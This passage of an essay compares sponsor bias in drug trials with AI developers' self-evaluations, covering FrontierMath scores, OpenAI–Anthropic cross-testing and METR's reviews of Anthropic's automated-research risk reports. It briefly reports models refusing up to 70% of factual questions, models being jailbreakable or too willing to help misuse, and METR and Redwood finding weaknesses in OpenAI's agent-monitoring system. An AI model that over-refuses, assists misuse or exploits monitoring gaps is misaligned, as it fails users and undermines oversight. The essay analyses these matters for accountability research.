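Let's assume that the sponsor effect in AI is the same size as Oostrom's estimate for psychiatric drugs, 0.17 standard deviations. (The standard deviation here is the spread of results across evaluations.) If researchers compare a group of developer-run evaluations with a separate group of outside ones, the number they need in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

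The effect, d, is measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With d = 0.17, n is about 540, so the study needs nearly 1,100 evaluations in all.

Matched pairs are much more efficient, because both results in a pair describe the same model and the same test. The number of pairs is:

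n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²

The new term, s, is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. If s is 0.5, about 70 pairs are enough. An s of 0.5 requires a correlation of about 0.88 between the two teams' results, which means they agree closely on which models do well and which do badly. The table gives the number of pairs for other correlations. Its last column uses a smaller effect of 0.10, which was Oostrom's estimate when she gave larger groups of patients more weight.

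| Correlation between the two teams' results | s | Pairs needed to detect 0.17 | Pairs needed to detect 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 30 | 80 |
| 0.88 | 0.50 | 70 | 200 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 270 | 780 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 540 | 1,570 |

Seventy pairs would be enough only if every pair were independent. In practice they might come from ten models with seven tests each, and a developer that is lenient on one test of a model is probably lenient on the others too. If leniency on different tests of the same model has a correlation of 0.3, the 70 pairs contain only as much information as 25 independent ones, and the study would need about 200 pairs.

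Developers also decide whether to give outside evaluators access to their models. A company that expects an embarrassing result is the least likely to agree, so the pairs of developer and outside results that researchers can collect may understate the sponsor effect.

### OpenAI's FrontierMath score

A developer's test and an outside evaluator's test can differ in many ways at once, as an early disagreement over a score shows. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. In April 2025 the research group Epoch AI, which had built the benchmark, tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%. The higher score favoured OpenAI, because skill at maths helps to sell a model.

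The gap between the two scores had several innocent explanations. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold or more computing power, and the two had used different problem sets, one of 180 problems and the other of 290. OpenAI had also tuned the released version of the model for everyday use. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, close to the one Epoch AI later measured.

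Differences in method and timing could therefore explain the whole gap. But they don't rule out commercial interest, because a company that wants a high score has a reason to spend more on computing and advertise its best figure. Similarly, the makers of olanzapine could have attributed any win over risperidone to the dose, but that wouldn't explain why they chose that dose. Epoch AI was also an imperfect control, because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

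### When rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment tests on each other's models, and both published the results in August. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so the other could test the model itself.

A rival has the opposite incentive to the developer, because it gains if the developer's model looks bad. Yet Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were aligned as well as its own models or better. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were too willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user's request conflicted with them, but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On one set of factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which kept their errors low.

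Anthropic's praise for OpenAI's o3 is decent evidence that it was not crudely favouring its own models. However, each company knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, so both had a reason to be polite.

The exercise could have measured favouritism directly if both companies had run one agreed test on both sets of models. Here is how the sums would work, with invented rates of bad behaviour:

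| | Claude model | GPT model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 5% | 12% |
| OpenAI's testers | 9% | 8% |

Anthropic's testers rate OpenAI's model 7 points worse than their own, and OpenAI's testers rate Anthropic's model 1 point worse than their own. These gaps average 4 points of favouritism per company. The calculation works even if one model really is worse, because that raises one gap and lowers the other by the same amount. It also works if one team is stricter with both models.

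Each company compared the other's models with its own, but the companies used different tests. A developer may have trained its models to avoid the behaviour that its tests measure, so those models would do well on the tests even if the grading were careful and fair. OpenAI wrote that it wasn't aiming for exact comparisons, because access differed and each company knew its own models so well.

### What developers report about social impact

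The largest comparison of developers with outside evaluators covers how much they report, not whether their results agree. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) covers 186 reports that developers published when they released models and 248 sources from after release. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties and 17 entirely from developers. In the other 20, developers tested their own models alongside other companies'.

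The team used a standard scheme to score how well these sources covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who prepare data and moderate content. It also interviewed developers.

Developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact was declining. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. In the interviews, developers said such disclosures get low priority unless they help with sales or legal compliance.

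The comparison partly favored third-party papers because of how they were selected. Reuel and colleagues searched for evaluations of each subject and kept only peer-reviewed work. A paper about bias will describe its bias tests in more detail than a general report on a new model does. The third-party papers would probably have scored higher even if developers had no commercial incentives.

The developers' omission of their own costs and labour is more revealing. Only a developer can give authoritative figures for these, so lack of access can't explain the omission. The developers could have left the figures out to protect trade secrets or to avoid the work of compiling them.

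This dataset might already allow a fairer test of commercial interest, because it records whether each model came from a company, a university, a government or a non-profit. Universities and companies both report on their own models, but universities usually have much less to sell. If companies reported less than universities on models of similar size and date, commercial interest would be a more likely explanation.

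Reuel and colleagues left out joint evaluations with bodies such as UK AISI and METR because those evaluations covered other subjects, such as biological weapons. We therefore can't infer from their findings whether developers are lenient when they test for catastrophic risks.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has twice published reviews of the conclusions about automated AI research in Anthropic's risk reports. The fear is that AI will speed up AI development so much that people can't keep it under control. These reviews are the closest thing to a paired comparison of a developer's and an outside evaluator's assessments of catastrophic risk, because METR judged the same models as Anthropic and saw much of the same evidence.

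In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. In its May review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. According to METR, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff and had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

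The survey's small size is a bigger problem than any single answer. Even if 15 randomly chosen employees all say that a model can't do their job, up to 18% of all staff might disagree. METR also criticised the survey's framing and coarse questions, and said Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic about the risk if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because it had its own test results, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a major field of research in the months since its release. Timing therefore explains part of the difference, since Anthropic couldn't have cited months of experience with a new model, but it doesn't excuse the miscounted answer.

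The disagreement over the August report was sharper. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions in Anthropic's current policy. First, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, or Anthropic must expect it to be. Second, AI automation must be a plausible cause of the faster progress, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other resources.

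Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report as well as the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the statements about the speed of research in the two versions and in METR's review.

| Source | How much faster research had become |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic's private report | A central estimate just below 2, more likely too high than too low, though "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
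| METR's calculation from one of the private report's leading indicators | 1.97 times |

METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public wording is literally true of the central estimate, but it hides how close the call was. If the true figure were equally likely to be above or below 1.97, with a standard deviation of 0.2, there would be a 44% chance that it was over 2. Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high. If we lower it to 1.8 for that reason, the chance is still 16%. (The 0.2 and the 1.8 are invented.)

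According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic said in the public report that it was "less confident" than before that it had not reached the threshold. A careful reader would have known that the answer was uncertain, but not that the company considered it plausible that it had passed the factor of 2.

The difference between the two versions of Anthropic's August report is better evidence about the company's incentives than the difference between Anthropic's report and METR's. METR had extra data and wrote three months later. But Anthropic wrote both versions of its own report about the same models, so differences in access, timing or method can't easily explain why one sounds more certain. The two versions had different audiences. Anthropic may have wanted to keep its estimate from competitors, or it may simply have shortened a long discussion, but in either case it could still have written "about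 two, and possibly more".

By November, Anthropic had changed its wording to say that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to a stock market filing quoted by Cotra. Progress since the summer could explain the change, and so could lawyers' habit of listing every risk in such filings. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

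### METR's own estimate of the speed-up

METR published a second document on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it made its own estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

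The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval is too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other assumptions, including about how task difficulty is distributed, and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa notes that most of these versions fit the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

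Most of the METR team settled on about 2 for well-specified tasks, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up and were confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

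These estimates can't be compared directly with Anthropic's threshold because the baselines differ. METR compared current progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the threshold is relative to the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If that rate was 20% above METR's average, a speed-up of 1.9 becomes 1.6, well short of the threshold. If AI was already adding 10% to progress during METR's baseline period, and progress without AI would have matched the threshold's baseline, 1.9 becomes 2.1, which is over the threshold.

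Anthropic privately estimated the speed-up at just below 2, close to METR's estimate of about 2. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. If there is a sponsor effect here, it is in what Anthropic told the public. That would fit the drug trials, where company funding made authors more likely to recommend a drug when the evidence was similar.

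The agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, though, because the index and the data both came from Anthropic, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. An error in Anthropic's benchmark scores would have misled both Anthropic and METR. Readers also cannot fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

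Anthropic's own published estimates were lower than METR's 1.9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, and about 1.7 from the card for a Haiku model. These differences don't necessarily mean that the company had been playing down its progress. Mowshowitz attributes the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 to the recent unreleased models that METR included, and the 1.5 figure was a minimum, so it doesn't contradict the others.

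It is also unclear which answer would suit Anthropic, since rapid progress appeals to investors but may worry regulators. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial speed-up.

News reports then simplified the finding. An Associated Press story, carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), opened by stating that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That sentence omitted the limit to well-specified tasks and the range from 1.3 to 3, which shows that a result can lose its qualifications even when no sponsor is involved.

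### Which way the disagreements run

METR faulted Anthropic for being too reassuring in both of its reviews of automated research. A sponsor effect would produce this pattern, but if such disagreements were equally likely to go either way, Anthropic would be the more reassuring side in both reviews one time in four. Both reviews also involve the same developer and evaluator.

METR also spent three weeks with Redwood Research, another AI safety group, looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found several, and OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected the working system. A paired comparison would require OpenAI's own rating of the same system from before the exercise.

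Reviewers who see only a developer's internal report can find flaws in its reasoning, but they can't know about a bad test result that the company left out. For example, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report.

Reviewers may also miss exaggerated dangers more often than understated ones, because people who check safety claims are looking for overconfidence about safety. A developer could test this by writing two versions of a risk assessment, one that overstates the danger and one that understates it by the same amount, and sending each to half of a group of reviewers. If the reviewers objected much more often to the reassuring version, some of the gap between developers' and outsiders' results would come from the outsiders' uneven scrutiny.

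## Trial registration, mandatory reporting and disclosure

Medicine's main defence against missing results is trial registration. Before a trial starts, its sponsor adds a dated entry to a public database that describes the treatments, the patients and the outcomes the trial will measure.

If a sponsor registers a trial and then doesn't publish the results, anyone can see that they are missing. Registration also makes it easier to catch outcome switching, in which researchers measure many outcomes and present a flattering one as the main result. If a trial of a useless drug measures 20 unrelated outcomes, there is a 40% chance that at least one will significantly favour the drug. If the sponsor has to name a single main outcome in advance, there is a 2.5% chance that this outcome will do so.

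Registration does not stop a sponsor from running an unfair trial, such as one that uses a weak rival drug or a badly chosen dose.

### The editors' rule and the US reporting law

The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes the editors of several leading journals, stopped accepting unregistered trials. According to Oostrom, sponsors had to register trials that began on or after 1 July 2005 before enrolling patients, and had until 13 September to register earlier trials.

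A company doesn't know at the start whether it will want to publish a trial, so under this rule it has to register just in case. The rule doesn't require anyone to report results, but a US law passed in 2007 does. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains that sponsors of trials covered by the law must register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results within 12 months of the primary completion date, when researchers finish collecting data on the main outcome.

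*The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* lists phase 1 drug trials, feasibility studies of medical devices and studies of behavioural treatments among the law's exemptions. Most of the more than 500,000 studies in the registry fall outside the law.

The FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of the clinical trials that very probably have to report results have posted none. On 30 March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials.

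The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is substantial even compared with the $35 million cost of an average late-stage trial, but sponsors have had little reason to expect a fine. Oostrom, citing a 2020 investigation, writes that the government had never imposed one, and *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports none in the past five years. By April the agency had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021 (Wicks and Clissold, 2026, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*). In October it sent formal notices to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

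Some of the trials on the FDA's list had public funding, though the agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, blamed companies that suppress unfavourable results. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that in France, companies had posted results within three years for 69% of the trials they completed in 2021, while public-sector researchers had done so for 21%. European law also sets a one-year deadline and allows fines. Better reporting by universities would improve the medical record, but it might not shrink the sponsor effect much, because universities have less reason to hide a particular company's failures.

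### What changed after registration

Drug companies do comply with registration and reporting rules when the FDA is examining the drug. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs that fell under the 2007 law with trials that didn't. Sponsors registered and posted results for all 41 trials under the law. Of the 101 trials outside it, they registered 64% and posted results for 10%.

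Of the 29 trials that weren't covered by the law and weren't positive, 10 were never published and 7 were published with a misleading interpretation. The law covered only six trials that weren't positive. All six were published, one of them with a misleading interpretation. With so few trials, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 17 of 29 versus 1 of 6 about one time in eleven. Turner's results for newer antidepressants differ in the same direction, but the two studies probably share some trials.

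Oostrom found a sponsor effect of 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones. The effect was 0.19 in unregistered trials and zero in registered ones.

The comparison by registration is quite uncertain. The difference of 0.19 has a confidence interval from roughly −0.01 to 0.39, so it is significant only at the 10% level. The registered trials also came about ten years later on average, and during that time norms of openness were changing and the 2007 law took effect. Oostrom says these causes are hard to separate.

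The sponsor effect may also have fallen partly because the mix of drugs being tested changed. She found a smaller effect for drugs that arrived later in their class, by about 0.03 standard deviations for each year after the first drug's approval. If later trials tested more of these drugs, the average sponsor effect would have fallen even without any new rule.

The cause of the improvement is unclear. Oostrom attributes most of the sponsor effect to publication bias, but registration evidently didn't get most trials published, since her data lacked results for most of the registered antidepressant trials. An end to outcome switching can't explain the improvement either, because she used the same standard outcomes for every trial. Sponsors may have still left many registered trials unpublished but stopped singling out the unfavourable ones, since outsiders could now see what was missing. Or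 too few registered trials may have been published to give a reliable answer.

### Large heart trials before and after 2000

The largest change in results was in heart disease trials funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 of these trials, all large and testing drugs or dietary supplements. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

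Researchers had registered all 25 of the later trials before publication and none of the 30 earlier ones. This split at 2000 is the study's main weakness, because anything else that changed around then would fit the data just as well as registration does. By 2000, for example, heart patients were getting better routine care, which left less for a new drug to improve. Companies may also have run short of good new heart drugs.

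Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations for the fall in successes. The later trials didn't face tougher comparisons, since 64% used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Leaving failed trials unpublished can't explain the fall. A loss of industry support can't explain it either, because companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials.

The change in the kind of outcome measured doesn't explain the fall in successes. About half of the earlier trials measured something like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which is easier to improve than survival, and only four of the later ones did. But among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, successes still fell from about 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

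The best evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main one. If researchers had been free to present that measure as the main result, between 48% and 56% of the later trials would have looked successful, depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded on their main measure. That is close to the old 57%, so outcome switching could have produced the earlier success rate, although no one has shown that the earlier researchers did it.

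However, 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before the registry opened in 2000, so many must have registered partway through. Late registration can still prevent outcome switching if nobody has yet seen which patients did better, but it is not the same as registering before the first patient enrols.

A convincing test would compare trials from the same years that differed only in whether they had to register. If one country had required registration two years before a similar country, researchers could have checked whether successful results became less common earlier in the first country.

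### Outcomes switched after registration

A registry entry is useful only if someone compares it with the published article. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale et al., 2019) did this for every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015, and found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of 67 (87%).

That figure includes minor lapses. A typical trial had planned about twelve secondary outcomes, and it was counted if it left out even one. However, 13 of the trials (19%) failed to report at least one planned main outcome, which is much harder to excuse. Authors also added 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of more than five per trial. The reporting guidelines allow such changes if authors declare them. Goldacre and colleagues disclosed the two outcomes they added to their own study after writing the plan.

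The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* published most of the letters it received, after an average delay of 150 days. All five journals had publicly endorsed the guidelines that the articles broke.

Goldacre and colleagues cite a review of 27 earlier studies, in which a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a main outcome. Where researchers checked whether switching outcomes favoured significant results, it did about half the time. These figures show that registration doesn't always prevent outcome switching, but they don't separate company trials from others, so they don't show that companies do it more than academics.

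Checking one trial took the team between one and seven hours. A journal could spend that long on each trial it publishes, but apparently none of the five was checking trials reliably.

### Disclosing financial ties

Disclosure leaves a study as it is and relies on readers to correct for the author's interests. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can make matters worse. In their experiment, people guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were high exaggerated more if they had to disclose that interest, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to compensate.

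Suppose the jar holds $10. An adviser with a secret interest might suggest $13. If the interest is disclosed, the adviser suggests $16. The guesser subtracts $2 and guesses $14, which is further from the true value than the guess would have been without disclosure.

A follow-up paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), examined two reasons for this. Advisers who expect their advice to be discounted may exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel that giving fair warning entitles them to push their own interests.

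Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these experiments make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. A doctor reading a report of a company's trial has no such clue, because the researchers may believe everything they wrote. The doctor also can't tell from a disclosure statement how much to discount their results.

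The psychologist Sunita Sah has found that how disclosing a conflict of interest affects advisers depends on what their profession expects of them. She described her research at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). In a financial setting, where people expected advisers to put themselves first, disclosure increased bias. In a medical setting, where the norm was to put patients first, it reduced bias, apparently by reminding advisers of their duty. Sah also found that having to disclose conflicts can lead people to avoid them so that they can report having none. She thinks disclosure works best this way because it doesn't depend on readers.

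Readers react inconsistently to disclosures. Sah cites a 2012 study by Kesselheim and colleagues in which disclosing industry funding made some doctors less willing to prescribe a drug in hypothetical cases, however rigorous the trial was. If doctors discount a rigorous trial as much as a sloppy one, they aren't correcting for bias very well. Sah has also found that busy people may take a disclosure as a sign of expertise and trust the author more.

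Oostrom notes that studies of what doctors actually prescribe haven't separated trials by funder. She roughly estimates that if doctors and regulators fully discounted sponsored results, prescriptions for psychiatric drugs would fall by 8% to 18% and approvals by 10%.

Readers of an AI developer's system card already know the developer's main conflict of interest, but not how much to discount the results because of it. If Sah's finding applies to AI developers, reminding staff of their conflict might help when they believe the public comes first, but backfire when they assume the company does.

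### STREAM and the legal duties of AI developers

A checklist called STREAM is the closest thing in AI to medicine's reporting guidelines. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, non-profits and AI companies. It covers benchmark tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons, though most of it would also apply to tests for other dangers.

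STREAM asks a developer to report the threat each test addresses, how it graded the answers, how it elicited the model's abilities, how well the model did and how that compares with human performance. It also asks how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed. If a detail would help someone build a weapon, the developer can show it to an outside body instead of publishing it, and that body vouches for it in the report.

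The checklist measures how well a developer reports its tests, not how good the tests are. The table compares the checklist with the rules for drug trials.

| Way to mislead readers | Rule for drug trials | What STREAM asks for | What a developer could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a bad result | Register the trial and post the results | Full details of each reported test | Leave the whole test out of the report |
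| Redefine success afterwards | Name the main outcome in advance | Which results would disprove the conclusion, and whether the developer preregistered them | State truthfully that it didn't preregister them |
| Test under easy conditions | Describe the treatments and patients | The model version, active safeguards and elicitation methods | Use weak elicitation and describe it accurately |
| Keep the best of several attempts | Register before enrolling patients | The number of runs and the uncertainty in the score | Count only the runs of the final design |

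STREAM is voluntary, but some reporting is now compulsory. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, summarizing their catastrophic risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. Developers may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger the public, but they must say what kind of information they removed. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, equal to about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its August rate.

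The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, document the tests and report serious incidents. Most of this information goes to regulators. Developers can comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, under which they send a full report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office and publish at most a summary.

Neither law requires developers to list their tests publicly before running them. California also requires a public report only when a model is released, so a company that cancels a model doesn't have to publish one. OpenAI could have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra without publishing any of its test results. This resembles the exemption for phase 1 drug trials, where many of the failures occur.

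Some AI researchers preregister their studies, as Järviniemi and colleagues at UK AISI did for their study of what makes models misbehave. Developers' safety frameworks partly serve the purpose of a registry entry, because they specify a danger and a threshold before the model exists. But they usually don't specify which tests the company will run, how intensively it will test the model or how many attempts it will count, and the company can revise the frameworks.

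### The Meta election study

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that even a full registry might not constrain a technology company, using Meta's research on the 2020 US election as their example. Meta and its academic partners had preregistered their studies and offered this as assurance that they hadn't hidden any results, but one study disclosed about three dozen departures from its plan.

Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content during the research. The researchers didn't disclose this when they published, so reviewers and editors couldn't take it into account. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare Meta's actions to putting air filters on factories only while someone measures the pollution.

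One of the studies tested the effect of Meta's algorithms by giving some users a chronological feed instead. Suppose 10% of the posts in the usual feed are inflammatory, compared with 6% in the chronological one. If temporary measures cut the first figure to 7%, the study compares 7% with 6%, and the algorithm appears to make little difference. This can happen even when every number is accurate and the researchers follow their plan exactly.

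Meta had a good reason to reduce inflammatory content during an election, and its measures may have been unrelated to the study. But preregistration couldn't reveal them, because it records what researchers plan to do, not how the company changes the product during the study. An AI developer could create the same problem by testing a model behind temporary filters or changing the model between the test and the release.

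A company can also look at the results before it registers a study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues make this point about registered reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and promises to publish the results whatever they are. The promise is meant to stop journals from favouring exciting results. But a company that already holds the data can analyse them privately and propose only the studies it knows will turn out well, so the journal guarantees publication of results that the company selected.

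Private piloting before registration is a bigger problem in AI than in medicine. A drug company can't secretly run a $35 million trial ten times and register the eleventh, but an AI developer can cheaply run many safety tests overnight before registering one.

### Logging every run

Records are also easier to keep in AI, because most safety tests are computer programs. A developer's testing software could automatically log the date, model version, safeguards, settings and score of each run. At the end of each day, it could send an outside body a digital fingerprint of the log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the log. The developer could keep the contents private until an auditor asked for them.

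A log would let readers correct for piloting. In the earlier example, a team that kept the lowest of ten pilots reported a rate of 5.4%. A reader who saw all ten in the log would estimate the true rate at about 10%. Without the log, nobody outside the company would know about the other nine pilots.

Logging would work best alongside a few other rules. Developers would register their main tests and pass marks before they had a finished model. The report at release would account for every registered test, including abandoned ones, and list any changes to the model or its safeguards since testing. Medicine's 12-month deadline for reporting results would be far too long, since OpenAI planned to replace GPT-6 Astra after about a month. The results should come out with the model, or within a few months if the company cancels it. Someone would also have to check the reports and impose fines, because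 enforcement has been the weakest part of the US law on drug trials.

Staff could still try out a test on a computer that isn't connected to the log, or chat with the model to see how it behaves. An auditor could catch some of this by comparing the log with the company's records of computing use, but small experiments would be easy to miss. It is also hard to say when a casual conversation becomes a test. Covering every conversation would be unworkable, so a rule would probably have to cover every automated run of anything resembling a registered test instead.

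Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that companies may do less internal research if they have to release it. They suggest that even requiring companies to disclose which experiments they have run, without the results, would help. For AI, regulators could also require a minimum set of tests, so that developers couldn't avoid reporting problems by not testing for them.

Preregistration can also put outsiders at a disadvantage. Independent researchers often work with existing data, and critics can dismiss such work as merely exploratory. They could dismiss a user's report of a dangerous flaw found by chance in the same way. A registry would help readers judge how often a model fails, but a single well-documented failure is worth investigating whether or not anyone planned to find it.

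## Separating the evaluator from the company that pays

Reporting rules only work if someone checks what a company reports, and the company often chooses and pays that person. The best experiment on this problem studied pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants that could pollute heavily must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial with 473 plants. The 240 control plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies repeated some of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned a bonus. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, describes the study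 as the first randomised trial of an environmental regulation.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. The auditors must have passed at least 52 of every 59 plants that broke the limit, typically by recording a false reading just below it.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the reform didn't work simply by replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

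Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Random assignment stops auditors from winning more business by being lenient. But an auditor with a fixed fee and no fear of checks might still save money by inventing readings without visiting the plant. Repeat measurements would catch that, though they might do little if the plant could still fire an honest auditor. The bonus is hard to judge separately because it began in the second year, and by then auditors had also learned that the checks were real.

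Gujarat's pollution audits had some advantages that AI evaluation lacks. The state had set a legal limit for each pollutant, any competent engineer could measure the pollutant, and a regulator could punish a plant that exceeded the limit. AI evaluators still argue about what to measure. But AI results should be easier to check in one respect, because a second team can test exactly the same version of a model. A factory's emissions change from week to week, so an honest auditor and an honest checker may get different readings.

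### How medicine limits the funder's control

Medicine has nothing that combines all of Gujarat's changes. Its safeguards mostly take one or two decisions away from the company.

In many large trials, a data monitoring board of outside doctors and statisticians sees the results while the trial is still running, but the company doesn't. If the company could see them, it might keep checking and stop the trial when the drug happened to look effective. With a useless drug and the usual 5% threshold, checking five times instead of once raises the chance of a significant result from 5% to 14%.

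A monitoring board can also stop a trial that is harming people, as the board for the government's 1989 trial of heart-rhythm drugs did when it saw the extra deaths. But in a company's trial, the company usually appoints and pays the board. During a large Merck trial of Vioxx, the board noticed more deaths and heart problems in one group and let the trial continue. Its chair owned Merck shares, NPR reported in 2006 in "Conflicted Safety Panel Let Vioxx Study Continue". That doesn't prove the shares affected the decision. Boards also have no say over which rival drug the company picks for comparison or how it words the conclusion.

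Publicly funded trials also take the choice of question away from the company. In the early 2000s the US National Institute of Mental Health funded CATIE, a trial that gave each of 1,493 people with schizophrenia one of five drugs. They included olanzapine, risperidone and quetiapine, the drugs that had repeatedly outperformed each other in their makers' trials. CATIE also included perphenazine, a cheap drug from the 1950s that no company had much reason to promote.

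In the publicly funded CATIE trial, about three quarters of the patients stopped taking their drug within 18 months. Olanzapine did best, with 64% stopping, but it caused the most weight gain. Perphenazine, an older drug, did about as well as risperidone (75% and 74% stopping) and at least as well as quetiapine (82%). The result embarrassed companies that had sold newer drugs as a big improvement. Drug companies supplied the medicines for free but didn't choose the comparison. Public funding didn't end the arguments about dose, because critics complained that CATIE allowed up to 30 mg of olanzapine a day, above the usual maximum.

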